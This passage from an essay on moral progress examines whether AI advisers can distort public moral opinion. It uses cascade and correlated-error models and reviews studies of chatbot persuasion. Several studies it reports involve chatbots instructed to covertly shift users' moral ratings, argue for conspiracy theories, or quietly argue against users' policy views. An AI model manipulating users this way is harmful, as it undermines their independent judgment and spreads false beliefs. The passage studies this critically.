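Wider inclusion isn't always an improvement, either. Buchanan and Powell warn that it may leave too little room for special ties such as family. People also disagree about what belongs in the moral circle, from fetuses to rivers. In *Moral Teleology* (2023), Sauer treats the expanding circle as one of many types of progress, and often a by-product of others.

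### Dropping groundless prohibitions

Some moral progress happens when people stop condemning things. Buchanan and Powell list lending at interest, homosexuality, masturbation and interracial marriage among the acts that many people once thought immoral and no longer do. They call the old rules "surplus moral constraints" and point out that such rules can cause guilt and misery even after the law has changed. Someone judging a new prohibition should therefore consider whether people will one day regard it as a surplus constraint too.

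It helps to know how groundless rules survive. Buchanan and Powell suggest several ways:

- A rule may mark who belongs to a group, as some food taboos do.
- It may have suited an earlier way of life. Violent codes of honour made some sense for herders with no police to stop thieves.
- It may serve a powerful minority.
- People may be unable to abandon it one at a time. Parents who stopped binding their daughters' feet risked leaving them unmarriageable unless other parents stopped too.
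- People may copy it from someone prestigious.

If a ban on leaving dogs alone would spread for reasons like these whether or not it did any good, its popularity is no evidence in its favour. An admired AI adviser could start the copying by itself.

Conservatives reply that a rule can have a use that nobody sees. Buchanan and Powell accept that this is possible. In an unjust society that gives unmarried mothers no support, the cruel stigma against them might conceivably protect more women than it hurts. But Buchanan and Powell deny that a rule's long survival shows that it is useful, since groundless rules can last for centuries. They also note that many predictions of disaster have failed, such as the warning that gay marriage would damage the institution of marriage. Trying a change in one place first can reveal a rule's hidden uses before everyone has given it up.

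Dropping a rule can also be a mistake. The rule against operating on people by force had very good grounds, but eugenicists persuaded the public to drop it. Calling a rule groundless is also a moral judgment. Buchanan and Powell assume the liberal view that a rule must ultimately serve the freedom and welfare of individuals, which a believer who thinks God forbids usury will not accept. Even on the liberal view, Prohibition is a hard case, because the infant deaths after repeal suggest that the ban had some grounds.

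### Appiah's three signs

In *What Will Future Generations Condemn Us For?* (2010), Appiah proposes three signs that later generations will condemn a practice. First, people have already heard the arguments against it. Second, its defenders invoke tradition, human nature or necessity instead of offering moral counterarguments. Third, its supporters practise "strategic ignorance", avoiding facts that would trouble them, as people who ate slave-grown sugar did.

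All three signs fit slavery, but they also fit the saloon in 1910 fairly well. Temperance arguments were decades old, the liquor trade defended itself by pointing to jobs and tax revenue, and a drinker could easily avoid thinking about other men's families. The fit is imperfect because Mill's argument from liberty was a real moral counterargument. Appiah warns that contemporaries can find it hard to tell a movement like abolition from one like Prohibition.

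People on opposite sides can use the signs with equal confidence. In GOOD's *What's the Present Day Equivalent of Slavery?*, a collection of responses to Appiah, Ezra Klein and Matt Yglesias chose industrial meat production, while Ross Douthat thought abortion fitted the signs "pretty neatly". It is especially easy to accuse someone of strategic ignorance, because anyone who doubts a claim can look like someone who doesn't want to know. People who questioned the satanic abuse stories faced much the same suspicion.

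The dog claim lacks the first sign, since hardly anyone had heard it before the adviser raised it, but any original moral discovery would lack it too. The other two signs are more useful to the owner as questions about their own conduct. "I have to work" may be a good reason or an excuse, and an owner who refuses to buy a camera should ask themselves why.

### Where the view came from

We have less reason to trust a moral view if the person who holds it would have held it whether or not it was right. Buchanan and Powell take an example from Alexis de Tocqueville, a letter by a French aristocrat of the old regime. She writes tenderly as a grandmother, then mentions that after a local tax protest the authorities broke the leader on the wheel and hanged thirteen others. She approves because the punishments will teach people to respect governors' wives and not throw stones in their gardens. Because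 of her rank, she had never had to answer to the villagers as equals, which explains her view but gives no reason to believe it.

Buchanan and Powell also say that moral judgments are more reliable, and so deserve more confidence, when people have good factual information, hear from those the practice harms, know the alternatives and take precautions against predictable biases.

Persuasion by a machine can fail this test in a new way. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which the chatbot was instructed to raise a person's rating of an immoral event on a nine-point scale if it started below five, and to lower it if it started above five. A participant who learned this could no longer take their change of mind as a sign that the new rating was better.

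But a bad origin doesn't make a view false. People have joined good causes to please a preacher or impress a neighbour. Learning that a view came from an unreliable source removes only the support that source gave it. The old view has an origin too. Most owners who think it's fine to leave a dog alone grew up among people who did so, and their jobs make the belief convenient. If they question only the new principle's origin, they give the familiar one an unfair advantage.

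### If there are no moral facts

Michael Huemer defends moral realism, the view that there are independent moral facts, which Williams assumed in his argument about moral catastrophe. According to Sauer and colleagues, Huemer argues that his opponents can't explain why the decline of slavery, torture and war is so recent and so consistent in direction. He believes people have been shedding biases and getting closer to the truth. Opponents reply that liberal values spread because they make people safer and help them cooperate, which would attract converts whether or not moral facts exist. In *Moral Teleology*, Sauer argues that societies have agreed on basic values all along, so there is no convergence for moral facts to explain.

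The owner doesn't have to settle this dispute before using the tests, although their meaning changes:

| Test | If there are moral facts | If there are none |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Of two conflicting judgments, at least one is false. | The person's own standards conflict, and they must choose which to keep. |
| Inclusion | People may have overlooked someone who really counts. | Leaving someone out may create a problem that a better rule would solve. |
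| Groundless prohibitions | People may believe in a duty that doesn't exist. | The rule may serve no purpose that people would endorse. |
| Origins | The view's source may have no connection with the moral facts. | People might give up the view if they knew how they came to hold it. |

Appiah's signs apply in the same way whether moral facts are independent of us or we build morality out of our deepest commitments, since the signs only predict opinion. Repugnance may be easier to rely on if we build morality, because we can then take the horror to express one of those commitments. A realist has to explain why a feeling of horror should be a guide to independent facts.

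Without moral facts, a theorist needs another way to say what makes a view better. *Progress*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes Philip Kitcher's proposal that a good solution is one that everyone affected would endorse in an ideal conversation, with full information and mutual sympathy. Eugenics would fail this test, because the people it sterilised would have had a say. But dogs can't join a conversation, so on questions about their treatment the result would depend on who spoke for them. Rahel Jaeggi would look at how a society learns instead of listing better outcomes. Sauer (2025), in *Trust the Process*, finds her reasons inadequate and sees nothing wrong with identifying cases of progress directly. Eugenics is also a problem for Jaeggi's approach, because eugenicists believed that they were learning from science.

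A definition of moral progress can also leave open which values to pursue. *Bounded Morality* (2026), a paper on moral reasoning in people and AI systems, defines progress as better performance on a fixed moral objective with fixed resources. By that definition, a eugenicist who sterilised people more efficiently would have made progress. The definition could therefore be used to test how well an adviser reasons from its principles, but not whether the principles are bad.

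People can be wrong about morality whether or not they believe in moral facts. Buchanan and Powell argue that a realist can get the facts wrong, and that someone who defines right principles as the product of ideal reasoning must admit that nobody reasons ideally. Admitting that they could be wrong should not leave people without convictions. Stokes (2017), in *Towards a new epistemology of moral progress*, argues that a good theory must let people revise their moral beliefs while still feeling bound by them, and that the pragmatist Richard Rorty's account fails to do this.

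### Whether argument improves morality

Most of these tests require reasoning, and many philosophers believe that reasoning has driven moral progress. Rehren and Blunden reviewed the evidence and concluded that "we have no idea" whether it has. They question the claim that large numbers of people reasoned their way to better beliefs. They set aside the possibility that a few people did so and prestige, law or conformity then spread those beliefs.

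Kumar and Campbell cite experiments like Schwitzgebel and Cushman's as evidence that people reason about consistency. But reading about the direct killing first changed ratings of the other case by only half a point on a seven-point scale. Abolition required a larger change, because people who had believed slavery was just had to decide that it was unjust. Small changes might add up if people reasoned this way often and the changes lasted, but Rehren and Blunden knew of no study that had measured how often this happens in everyday life or how long the changes last.

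The rest of the evidence is that, historically, societies that learned more about the people they mistreated also came to treat them better, supposedly through reasoning. Rehren and Blunden object that a society can become better informed and more tolerant without the same individuals changing in both ways. Tolerance may also come first, since tolerant people are more willing to meet outsiders and learn about them, or prosperity might cause both changes. And where knowledge did change minds, it may have done so through feeling rather than reasoning. Research on contact between groups suggests that it reduces prejudice mainly by easing anxiety and encouraging empathy.

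Rehren and Blunden undermine confidence in the effect of reasoning, particularly the confidence of theorists who offer activists a recipe for progress. They do not claim that reasoning has no effect, and their standard of proof is hard for any explanation of historical change to meet, including explanations that appeal to emotion.

Their conclusion matters for an AI adviser because argument is its main strength. It can answer every objection patiently at any hour, but nobody knows whether that would improve a population's moral views. Winning many arguments wouldn't show that it had improved anyone's morals. An owner should still check the adviser's reasoning, since an argument can give one person a good reason even if arguments have seldom changed societies. But the adviser might help owners more by showing them recordings of their own dogs than by arguing with them.

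People may also reason better with others. The Stanford Encyclopedia entry cites Hugo Mercier's view that people reason well when they have to defend their opinions to others who disagree, and evidence that members of small groups change their minds when they find they can't justify a decision. An adviser that talks to each owner separately gives them little opportunity to reason this way.

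## Count independent judgments

Agreement is evidence only to the extent that people judged for themselves. By the time the dog bill comes to a vote, polls might show that 80 per cent of the public oppose leaving dogs alone all day, and an owner's vet and three other chatbots might agree. An owner who still has doubts may feel foolish, but we can't tell from the 80 per cent how many people formed their own judgment.

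### What independent agreement is worth

Suppose the question has a right answer, and each person has their own evidence, which points to that answer 70 per cent of the time. Someone who decides alone is wrong 30 per cent of the time. If 100 people each decide alone and then vote, the majority is wrong only about once in 110,000 votes. Each person's mistakes are unrelated to everyone else's, so more than half of them are seldom wrong at once.

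In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published the general result that a majority becomes more reliable as the number of voters grows, provided that they judge independently and each is right more often than not. The second condition can easily fail on a moral question. If a shared upbringing pushes people towards the wrong answer, so that each is right only 40 per cent of the time, the majority in a group of 100 is wrong about 97 per cent of the time. Polling more Roman citizens about slavery would only have made the wrong answer look more certain.

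### Informational cascades

The first condition fails when people copy each other. In an informational cascade, people copy earlier choices and ignore their own evidence, so their agreement stops adding information. In *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992) showed that this can happen even when everyone reasons well and nobody cares about fitting in. In their model, people decide one after another, and each sees what earlier people chose but not the evidence they had.

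Suppose that dog owners are deciding in turn whether to stop leaving their dogs alone, and that an owner whose total evidence is evenly balanced goes by their own:

1. The first owner has only their own evidence. It points towards stopping, so they stop.
2. The second owner can infer what the first one's evidence was. If their own also points towards stopping, they stop too. If it points the other way, the two pieces cancel out, and they carry on as before.
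3. If the first two both stopped, the third owner stops whatever their own evidence shows, because it is one piece against two.
4. The fourth owner knows that the third would have stopped in any case, and so learns nothing from that choice. They face the same two pieces of evidence as the third owner did, and they stop as well. So does everyone after them.

If the first two owners disagree, the third is in the same position as the first, so the outcome depends on the first pair to agree. Both members of a pair are right with probability 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.49, and both are wrong with probability 0.3 × 0.3, or 0.09. The first pair to agree is therefore wrong with probability 0.09 / (0.49 + 0.09), or about 15.5 per cent. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) uses this version of the model. In the 1992 version, people with balanced evidence toss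 a coin, which makes their choices less informative and raises the figure to about 24.7 per cent.

On average, only three or four owners use their own evidence before the copying starts. When a million owners have stopped, an outsider has no more reason to think them right than if two people had looked into the matter separately and agreed. The outcome also depends heavily on the chance order in which owners decide. If two owners have evidence for stopping and two have evidence against, everyone follows whichever pair decides first.

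| How people decide | How often the result is wrong |
|---|---|
| One person alone | 30% |
| Majority of 100 people, each deciding alone | about 0.001% |
| People deciding in turn and copying a lead of two | 15.5% |
| Everyone following one adviser who is right 90% of the time | 10% |

The last row is a cascade with a single leader. Bikhchandani and colleagues prove that if the best-informed person decides first, everyone else copies them. Each follower is being sensible, because the leader's evidence is better than their own. If the adviser is right 90 per cent of the time and an owner's own evidence is right 70 per cent of the time, an owner whose evidence contradicts the adviser should still think the adviser's answer about 79 per cent likely.

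This deference hurts the group. If three such owners compared notes, the probability that the adviser is right would fall to about 41 per cent, and they would have good reason to reject its answer. But each has already deferred, so none of them finds out about the other two. When the adviser is wrong, everyone is wrong, and no minority is left to make people look again. In the 1992 model, later people do better when the first person is slightly less accurate than they are, rather than slightly more, because the second person then uses their own evidence.

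Real cascades are probably less complete than this. In the model, people see earlier choices but not the reasons for them. According to the 2021 review, the group would almost certainly end up right if each person could also see the evidence behind those choices. The same happens if a few people occasionally have overwhelming evidence and act on it. An owner can get some of this benefit by asking the neighbours why they changed their minds, instead of counting how many did.

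### Availability cascades and hidden doubts

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), the economist Timur Kuran and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein described another way agreement can reinforce itself. People tend to judge how common or serious something is by how easily they can think of examples. In an availability cascade, people find a claim more plausible the more they hear it, so they repeat it, and others hear it more. A dozen newspaper confessions make it easy to picture a miserable dog, but they don't show how most dogs spend the day.

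Kuran and Sunstein gave the example of Alar, a chemical that American growers sprayed on apples. In 1989 a television programme reported that it could give children cancer. Frightened parents stopped buying apples and the manufacturer withdrew Alar, although the danger was probably much smaller than the programme suggested.

Reputation also drives these cascades. People who doubt the claim keep quiet or pretend to agree because they don't want to seem callous. Suppose 60 people in 100 believe the claim about dogs and 40 doubt it, but 30 of the doubters tell pollsters they believe it. The poll then shows 90 to 10. Someone who is undecided may take the 90 as evidence and come to agree sincerely, and the ten open doubters look more eccentric than before.

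The eugenics movement had silent doubters of this kind, among them the geneticist T. H. Morgan. An anonymous survey can reveal hidden doubts, because people who answer it have nothing to fear. But asking people only what they believe won't reveal an informational cascade, since those who copied others are sincere. To detect a cascade, a pollster has to ask how they came to their belief and what evidence they had seen by then.

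### The effective number of judges

Most agreement falls somewhere between 100 separate judgments and one judgment copied 99 times. Statisticians have a formula for such cases. If n people judge a question and the correlation between their errors is r, they are worth

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. The correlation is 0 if one person's mistake gives no hint about whether another is mistaken too, and 1 if they always go wrong together. The formula comes from averaging. The average of many independent estimates varies less than any one of them, and shared errors reduce that benefit. The effective number is how many independent judges would give an equally steady average.

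If the errors of 1,000 people have a correlation of just 0.1, the group is equivalent to 1,000 / 100.9, or about 10, independent judges. Adding more people hardly helps, because the effective number can never exceed 1/r, which is 10 here, even for a million people. Ten independent judges who are each right 70 per cent of the time reach the wrong verdict about 10 per cent of the time, if a coin settles ties, so they do no better than one adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time.

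The formula assumes that the correlation r is the same for every pair of people, and nobody knows its true value for the public's moral opinions. But 0.1 is a weak correlation, and r could easily be higher among people who share schools, newspapers and an AI adviser.

### Why several chatbots count as one or two

The three other chatbots that agree with the adviser add less than three people would. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula to nine AI models from seven developers. Each model classified 1,000 pairs of sentences by whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli counted an answer as wrong if it differed from the majority answer of 100 human annotators. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine were worth about 2.2 independent judges. Ten human annotators on the same sentences were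 worth about 5.8.

The majority verdict of the nine models was right 72.0 per cent of the time, hardly better than the best single model at 71.8 per cent. If the models had judged independently, the majority verdict would have been right about 94 per cent of the time. Even when all nine agreed, they were wrong in 9.1 per cent of cases, compared with about 0.02 per cent for independent judges.

Choosing models from different companies didn't solve the problem, since the most closely correlated pair was Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors more alike. But the task has little to do with morality, and some of the "errors" may have been reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences.

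Researchers have found the same pattern in other kinds of question. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average error correlation of 0.77, while the usual range for human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. By the formula, three models with that correlation are worth about 1.2 independent judges. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which got a multiple-choice question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 per cent of the time. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that two models with no publicly known link, built by different companies, gave the same answer on 99.87 per cent of the questions both got wrong. It also found that more accurate models had more closely correlated errors, so better models may not be more independent.

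One likely reason is that AI models learn from the same material. Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) point out in *Introducing talkie* that modern models are all closely related because they all learned from the web, directly or through other models' output.

Disagreements between models can still be useful. In the Colombian test, a majority vote of 15 models was right 84.3 per cent of the time, while the best single model was right 90.5 per cent. But on 98.4 per cent of the questions at least one model had the right answer, and the majority often outvoted it. The votes alone don't show which dissenting answer is right, so someone who consults several chatbots will usually learn more by reading and checking the reasons given by any that disagree than by counting the ones that agree.

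### People who asked the same adviser

A thousand owners who all repeat what one AI adviser told them count as one independent judgment. The effect on a vote can be nearly as bad even when most people still think for themselves. Suppose each person in a large population would be right 70 per cent of the time when judging independently, but 30 per cent of them instead copy an adviser who is right 90 per cent of the time. When the adviser is wrong, all the copiers are wrong, and so are 30 per cent of the remaining 70 per cent, so 51 per cent of the population is wrong.

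If fewer than two-sevenths of a large population (about 29 per cent) copy the adviser, the majority would almost never be wrong. Above that share, the majority is wrong whenever the adviser is, even if about seven people in ten still use their own evidence. Whether that many people would copy depends on how persuasive the adviser is.

The owner therefore needs to know where the people who agree got their view, and should count everyone who relied on the same source as one judgment. A vet's opinion is independent evidence if it comes from twenty years of treating anxious dogs, but not if it comes from reading the adviser's summary last week, whatever the vet's qualifications. The four authorities on feeble-mindedness were also qualified, but they relied largely on Goddard's data. Opinions formed before the adviser raised the subject are especially useful, and so are opinions from places where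 few people use the adviser.

### Whether an adviser is independent of its era

The adviser may not be an extra judge, even though it belongs to no party and faces no pressure from neighbours. It learned from what people wrote, so it may only be repeating the opinions of its time. Researchers can investigate this with historically bounded models, which are language models trained only on text written before a fixed date.

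The best known is Talkie, which Levine and colleagues trained on books, newspapers, journals, patents and court cases published in English before 1931. In September 2026, Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues compared it with GPT-5.5 in *Time Machine Experiments*. They had both models complete twelve sentences with a moral verdict and a reason. One sentence was about a married woman who takes a paid job when her husband can already support the household. The models gave opposite verdicts on ten of the twelve. Talkie disapproved of interracial marriage on the grounds that racial differences were "hostile to harmony in marriage". It called spanking a naughty child justifiable.

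Ten out of twelve doesn't estimate how often the two models would disagree about morality in general, because Yakura and colleagues chose questions on which people disagree, including abortion, euthanasia and the death penalty. They took four of the questions from a list ranked by how far American opinion had moved. They also had to force GPT-5.5 to pick a side, because it hadn't done so in 94 of 300 trial answers.

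Talkie's answers also don't show what people in 1930 thought. They matched the majority on only five of the eight questions for which the researchers had early Gallup polls, the oldest from 1936. Polay, Farr and Jack (2026) object in *The Archive is Not a Toy* that its training text leaves out handwritten and non-English sources, and that white, male and elite writers probably dominate what remains. Talkie can also list laws that Franklin Roosevelt signed as president, so some later text got through the filters.

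Other models trained only on text from a past period also reflect the prejudices of their sources. Kocur (2026) warns in *Wieszcz-XIX* that models trained on Polish text up to 1918 produce antisemitic statements. Grigorian and Yaghoobian (2026) found in *TIMECAPSULE* that a model trained on mainly British text from 1800 to 1875 preserved that period's prejudices about empire and gender. So an AI adviser built in 1930 would probably have shared many of the opinions in its training text, and its agreement with educated opinion would have added almost no evidence for that opinion.

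None of the twelve questions concerns eugenics or Prohibition, so the study doesn't show whether Talkie would have supported forced sterilisation or the ban on alcohol. This would be worth testing, because critics such as Heron, Chesterton and Darrow had published their objections before 1931. A researcher could ask Talkie about the sterilisation laws, then show it Heron's criticisms of the data and see whether its verdict changed. A model that changed its verdict for good arguments but not for bad ones would be doing more than repeating the views of its time.

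Today's advisers have the same weakness. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) argue that models trained on present-day text and preferences absorb the moral blind spots in them and could entrench those blind spots by passing them back to users. They propose training AI systems to learn how moral views have changed over the centuries, and they built 18 models from historical texts to do this. But they started from Llama 3, a modern model, so what their models learned is not limited to what people wrote in the past.

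An adviser that says what most people already believe therefore deserves little weight as an extra judge. But hardly anyone held the claim about dogs before the adviser did, so the adviser can't have copied it from majority opinion. It may still have picked the claim up from a small group of writers, or its developer's training may have made it unusually sensitive to animal suffering. The claim's novelty removes one reason to discount it, but isn't evidence for it.

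### How an adviser could break a cascade

An AI adviser could also help people escape a cascade. Some users may tell a chatbot about doubts they hide from their neighbours. An adviser with millions of users could report, without naming anyone, that 40% of people privately doubt what 90% say in public. It could also point out that a hundred articles about lonely dogs all cite the same study.

In theory, a little new information can be enough to break a cascade. People in a cascade have added nothing to the evidence of the few who decided first, so a newcomer's information only has to offset that small amount. Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated the effect of public information when each person's own evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. Without public information, the thousandth person is in a correct cascade 81 per cent of the time. If about ten pieces of public information arrive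 along the way, each no better than one person's evidence, the figure rises to 98 per cent.

They also describe a possible real case from New Mexico. In one village, the share of farmers growing a new hybrid corn, which yielded three times as much as the old kind, rose from zero in 1945 to 60 per cent in 1947. It fell to 3 per cent two years later, after the villagers decided that the new corn tasted worse.

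This makes the hopeful reply plausible, but the calculation is about idealised people, and the adviser's report would itself come from a single source. If everyone believed its count of the doubters, they could start a new cascade in the opposite direction. Weak early information can also do harm. In the 1992 paper's example, sketchy medical reports about oat bran set off a food fad. A chatbot that tends to agree with its users might also draw out doubts as easily as it draws out confessions. The adviser would have to publish how it asked the question, so that others could repeat the survey without it.

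It would also have to ask people directly, because published text doesn't contain the doubts people were afraid to publish. An AI trained on the books and journals of 1915 would not have had access to what Morgan wrote privately to Davenport.

The order of speaking also matters. In the 1992 model, a group can do better when its best-informed member decides last, because the others have already acted on their own evidence. This order is unlikely to arise by itself, according to the paper, but a developer could build it into an adviser. The adviser could ask owners what they have noticed about their dogs and what they think of leaving them alone, record the answers, and only then give its opinion.

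## Find out how far the AI adviser has moved opinion

Once about 30 per cent of people copy an adviser, its mistakes can decide a vote. Whether the dog adviser could win that many followers depends on how much one conversation changes a person's mind, how many users have one, and how many of them then act on it. Researchers have measured each of these, but rarely together, and mostly on questions people had already encountered.

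### Moral judgments after a conversation

*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports the experiment in which a chatbot pushed low ratings of an immoral event up and high ones down. Yue Teng and colleagues recruited 53 young adults through the University of Hong Kong. Each person rated eight events from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one, a manager promotes a relative who does her job badly. In another, a teacher hits a sleepy student's hand with a ruler. Earlier volunteers had found the events moderately wrong and weren't very sure about them, which left room for change.

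After each rating, the participant talked with a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the conversations, the chatbot tried to change the rating without saying so. In the other four, it discussed a harmless topic, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs. The participant rated the event again right after the conversation and once more two weeks later.

Among the 26 people whom the chatbot pushed towards a stricter view, the average rating rose from 3.19 to 4.44, and was 4.67 after two weeks. Among the 47 whom it pushed towards leniency, the average fell from 7.48 to 6.98 and then to 6.81. The average control rating hardly changed. Participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, so the researchers infer that nobody noticed the persuasion.

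Part of this change could have happened without any persuasion. People's ratings vary from day to day, and someone who gives an unusually low one will probably give a higher one next time (regression to the mean). The chatbot always pushed ratings towards the middle of the scale, where extreme ratings tend to drift anyway. The control group's average rating can't show this drift, because high and low ratings move in opposite directions and cancel out.

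Teng and colleagues answer this objection by splitting the control ratings into high and low ones. Neither group changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, while the ratings the chatbot targeted did. So regression to the mean doesn't explain the immediate effect.

The two-week result is less secure. By then the high control ratings had fallen towards the middle and the low ones seemed to have risen, without any persuasion, while the targeted ratings stayed roughly where the chatbot had left them. The difference made by persuasion was therefore shrinking, although the researchers conclude that the effect lasted. To know how much of it remained, we would need to compare the change from first rating to last with the change in matching controls, and the researchers don't report that comparison. Their suggestion that the effect grew stronger has little support.

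Another problem is that the control group discussed cats. Five minutes of thinking about nepotism might moderate anyone's opinion of it, whatever the chatbot said. A chatbot that discussed the same event without taking sides would have been a better comparison.

*Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (Lyu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is much less vulnerable to regression to the mean. The researchers randomly assigned 124 people to one of two versions of GPT-4o. One version argued for following moral rules that nobody may break (deontology), and the other argued for doing whatever produces the most well-being overall (utilitarianism). Participants judged 20 moral dilemmas alone, discussed the same 20 with their chatbot a week later, and judged them alone again two weeks after that. The two groups began with similar views, so any natural drift should have affected both alike.

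After the conversations, the groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in how strongly they favoured rules and by 0.98 in how strongly they favoured good consequences. A standard deviation measures how widely people's scores spread. If the scores follow a bell curve, a gap of 0.98 means the average person in the utilitarian chatbot's group was more utilitarian than about 84 per cent of the other group. Two weeks later the gaps had shrunk to 0.53 for rules and 0.73 for consequences, and the average person in the utilitarian chatbot's group was more utilitarian than about 77 per cent of the other group.

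Participants saw the same dilemmas each time, so they may partly have remembered their earlier answers. They also discussed all 20 with the chatbot, which is far more moral instruction than most users would sit through. But in a second experiment, Lyu and colleagues found that the shifts carried over to people's views of disputed public policies. This kind of influence could matter more than persuasion about one practice, because someone who had learned from a chatbot to judge everything by total well-being might later accept a sterilisation law that the chatbot had never mentioned.

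### False claims can persuade as well as true ones

A persuasive adviser would be less dangerous if it were harder to convince people of false claims than of true ones. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated their belief in it from 0 to 100. They then discussed it with an AI model instructed to argue either for or against the theory. About nine in ten of the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief.

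| Model | Arguing for the theory | Arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, with instructions to be accurate | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

The truth had no consistent advantage unless the instructions required accuracy. Under that requirement, GPT-4o declined to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations, and was less persuasive when it did promote it. It still raised belief somewhat by choosing true facts that suggested a false conclusion. GPT-5.2 mostly refused to promote the theories, and belief fell by 14.0 points among the people it was meant to persuade.

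The truth had an advantage in some other respects. In the first experiment, arguments against a theory moved 16 per cent of people by 40 points or more, while arguments for one moved 7 per cent that far. When a second conversation corrected the false claims, people ended up believing the theory less than they had at the start. But that correction came within minutes, whereas the eugenicists' false premise about a single gene went without an effective public correction for years.

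Costello and colleagues chose people who were undecided, as most people would be when they first heard a new moral claim. The study's results apply best to the claim's factual premise, such as how badly dogs suffer, because a bad moral principle contains no factual error for an accurate model to avoid.

### Why people give way

People may yield to an AI partly because they don't bother to argue with it. *From People to Prompts* (Tomaino, 2026) describes experiments in which participants discussed a matter of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or the evening. Some believed they were talking to a chatbot and others to a person, but a language model wrote all the replies. People who thought they were talking to a chatbot argued back less and changed their minds more. Many had assumed that an AI's position is fixed, so they saw no point in trying to change it.

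Most people have little at stake in when they exercise, and they might defend a moral conviction harder. But an owner who doesn't bother to object to the dog adviser never finds out whether it could have answered the objection.

Trust in an adviser explains less of its influence than one might expect. Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, gave people advice on everyday choices between their own interests and someone else's, attributing the same advice to either an AI system or a human philosopher. People trusted the human more, but the AI persuaded them just as much. In a second experiment, participants first used a real chatbot that gave either sensible or irrelevant advice. The quality of that advice made no difference to how far they followed the chatbot later.

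In their third experiment, advice with good reasons was no more persuasive than advice with none, though absurd reasons may have made it less persuasive. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) also found that people followed the advice whether or not it came with an argument. It suggests that people find moral dilemmas a burden and accept almost any advice that relieves them of it.

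*A phenomenon of AI-conformity* (Venerina, Koch and colleagues, 2026) found that people followed a supposed AI's moral answers more when it gave reasons. The 165 participants, in Russia, answered moral dilemmas alone, after hearing a group of six actors, or after hearing what they believed was an AI system (actually a researcher playing recordings in a synthetic voice). On most dilemmas, the actors and the supposed AI gave answers most people would reject. Participants followed the supposed AI nearly as much as the human group when it gave a sentence or two of justification, but noticeably less when it gave only its answer.

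The difference may lie in the advice, since people might accept an ordinary recommendation without reasons but want reasons before they accept a strange one. Neither study tested this explanation. If it is right, an adviser with a new moral concern would have to argue for that concern, and AI systems are good at producing arguments.

Costello and colleagues pooled their four experiments and found that people who trusted AI more changed their beliefs more in either direction, while frequent users of AI changed theirs less. Political views and age made no reliable difference. Trust in AI can also grow with experience. According to Knowledge at Wharton, the business school's online publication, one of the professors behind the Wharton study of ethical advice used to love Appiah's ethics column in the New York Times, but stopped reading it after running the experiment.

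### What happens in ordinary use

Nearly all of these experiments arranged for people to discuss the topic with an AI. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that getting people's attention is much harder than persuading them. He describes a British study in which researchers had to pay more than 42,000 people to discuss political issues with 19 language models. The participants' attitudes moved by about 10 points on a 100-point scale.

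Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built a chatbot service to see what happens when users choose their own topics. They recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it. After four weeks of normal use, they randomly divided the users into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view on universal basic income, a regular payment from the government to everyone, whenever there was an opportunity in conversation. The other two groups used an ordinary chatbot, and one of them then had a single open debate about basic income with an AI.

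Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, and the one open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a bell curve, the first would move someone in the middle of the population to about the 51st percentile, and the second to about the 64th. The researchers also estimated the effect on a vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month. Hidden persuasion would have shifted the vote by about one percentage point, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero, and the open conversation would have shifted it by 21 points.

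Much of the difference arose because the AI had few chances to bring up basic income. After five weeks, only a third of the hidden persuasion group had seen it mentioned. The researchers then added economic news stories and suggested topics to the service, but 40 per cent of the group still never saw it mentioned. Even among people who saw an argument, the estimated effect was only 0.068. One likely reason is that the hidden arguments were brief, with a median of 54 words per conversation, compared with 212 in the open debate.

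People in the hidden-persuasion group were also slightly more likely to call the chatbot biased, and less willing to recommend it or keep using it. A company that pushed harder could lose customers before it changed many people's opinions.

Velez and colleagues tested one policy, not a moral accusation. A chatbot might persuade people more than theirs did, because they restrained it so that people wouldn't notice and changed only its instructions, whereas a developer could also train a model to persuade. But the effect might be smaller in ordinary use, because they paid people to hold at least ten conversations a week and picked a subject that comes up easily. Everyday questions about money and work made up 4.5 per cent of conversations on the service, and abortion only 0.04 per cent.

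Some users ask an AI adviser for moral verdicts, so it can influence their opinions without raising the subject itself. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used AI classifiers to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude from one week in December 2025. They found severe cases of users handing their moral judgment over to Claude in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In the moderate and severe cases, users typically asked whether they were in the wrong, or what kind of person their partner was. Claude gave confident verdicts, such as calling someone "toxic" or "narcissistic". Users appeared to accept these verdicts and rarely pushed back.

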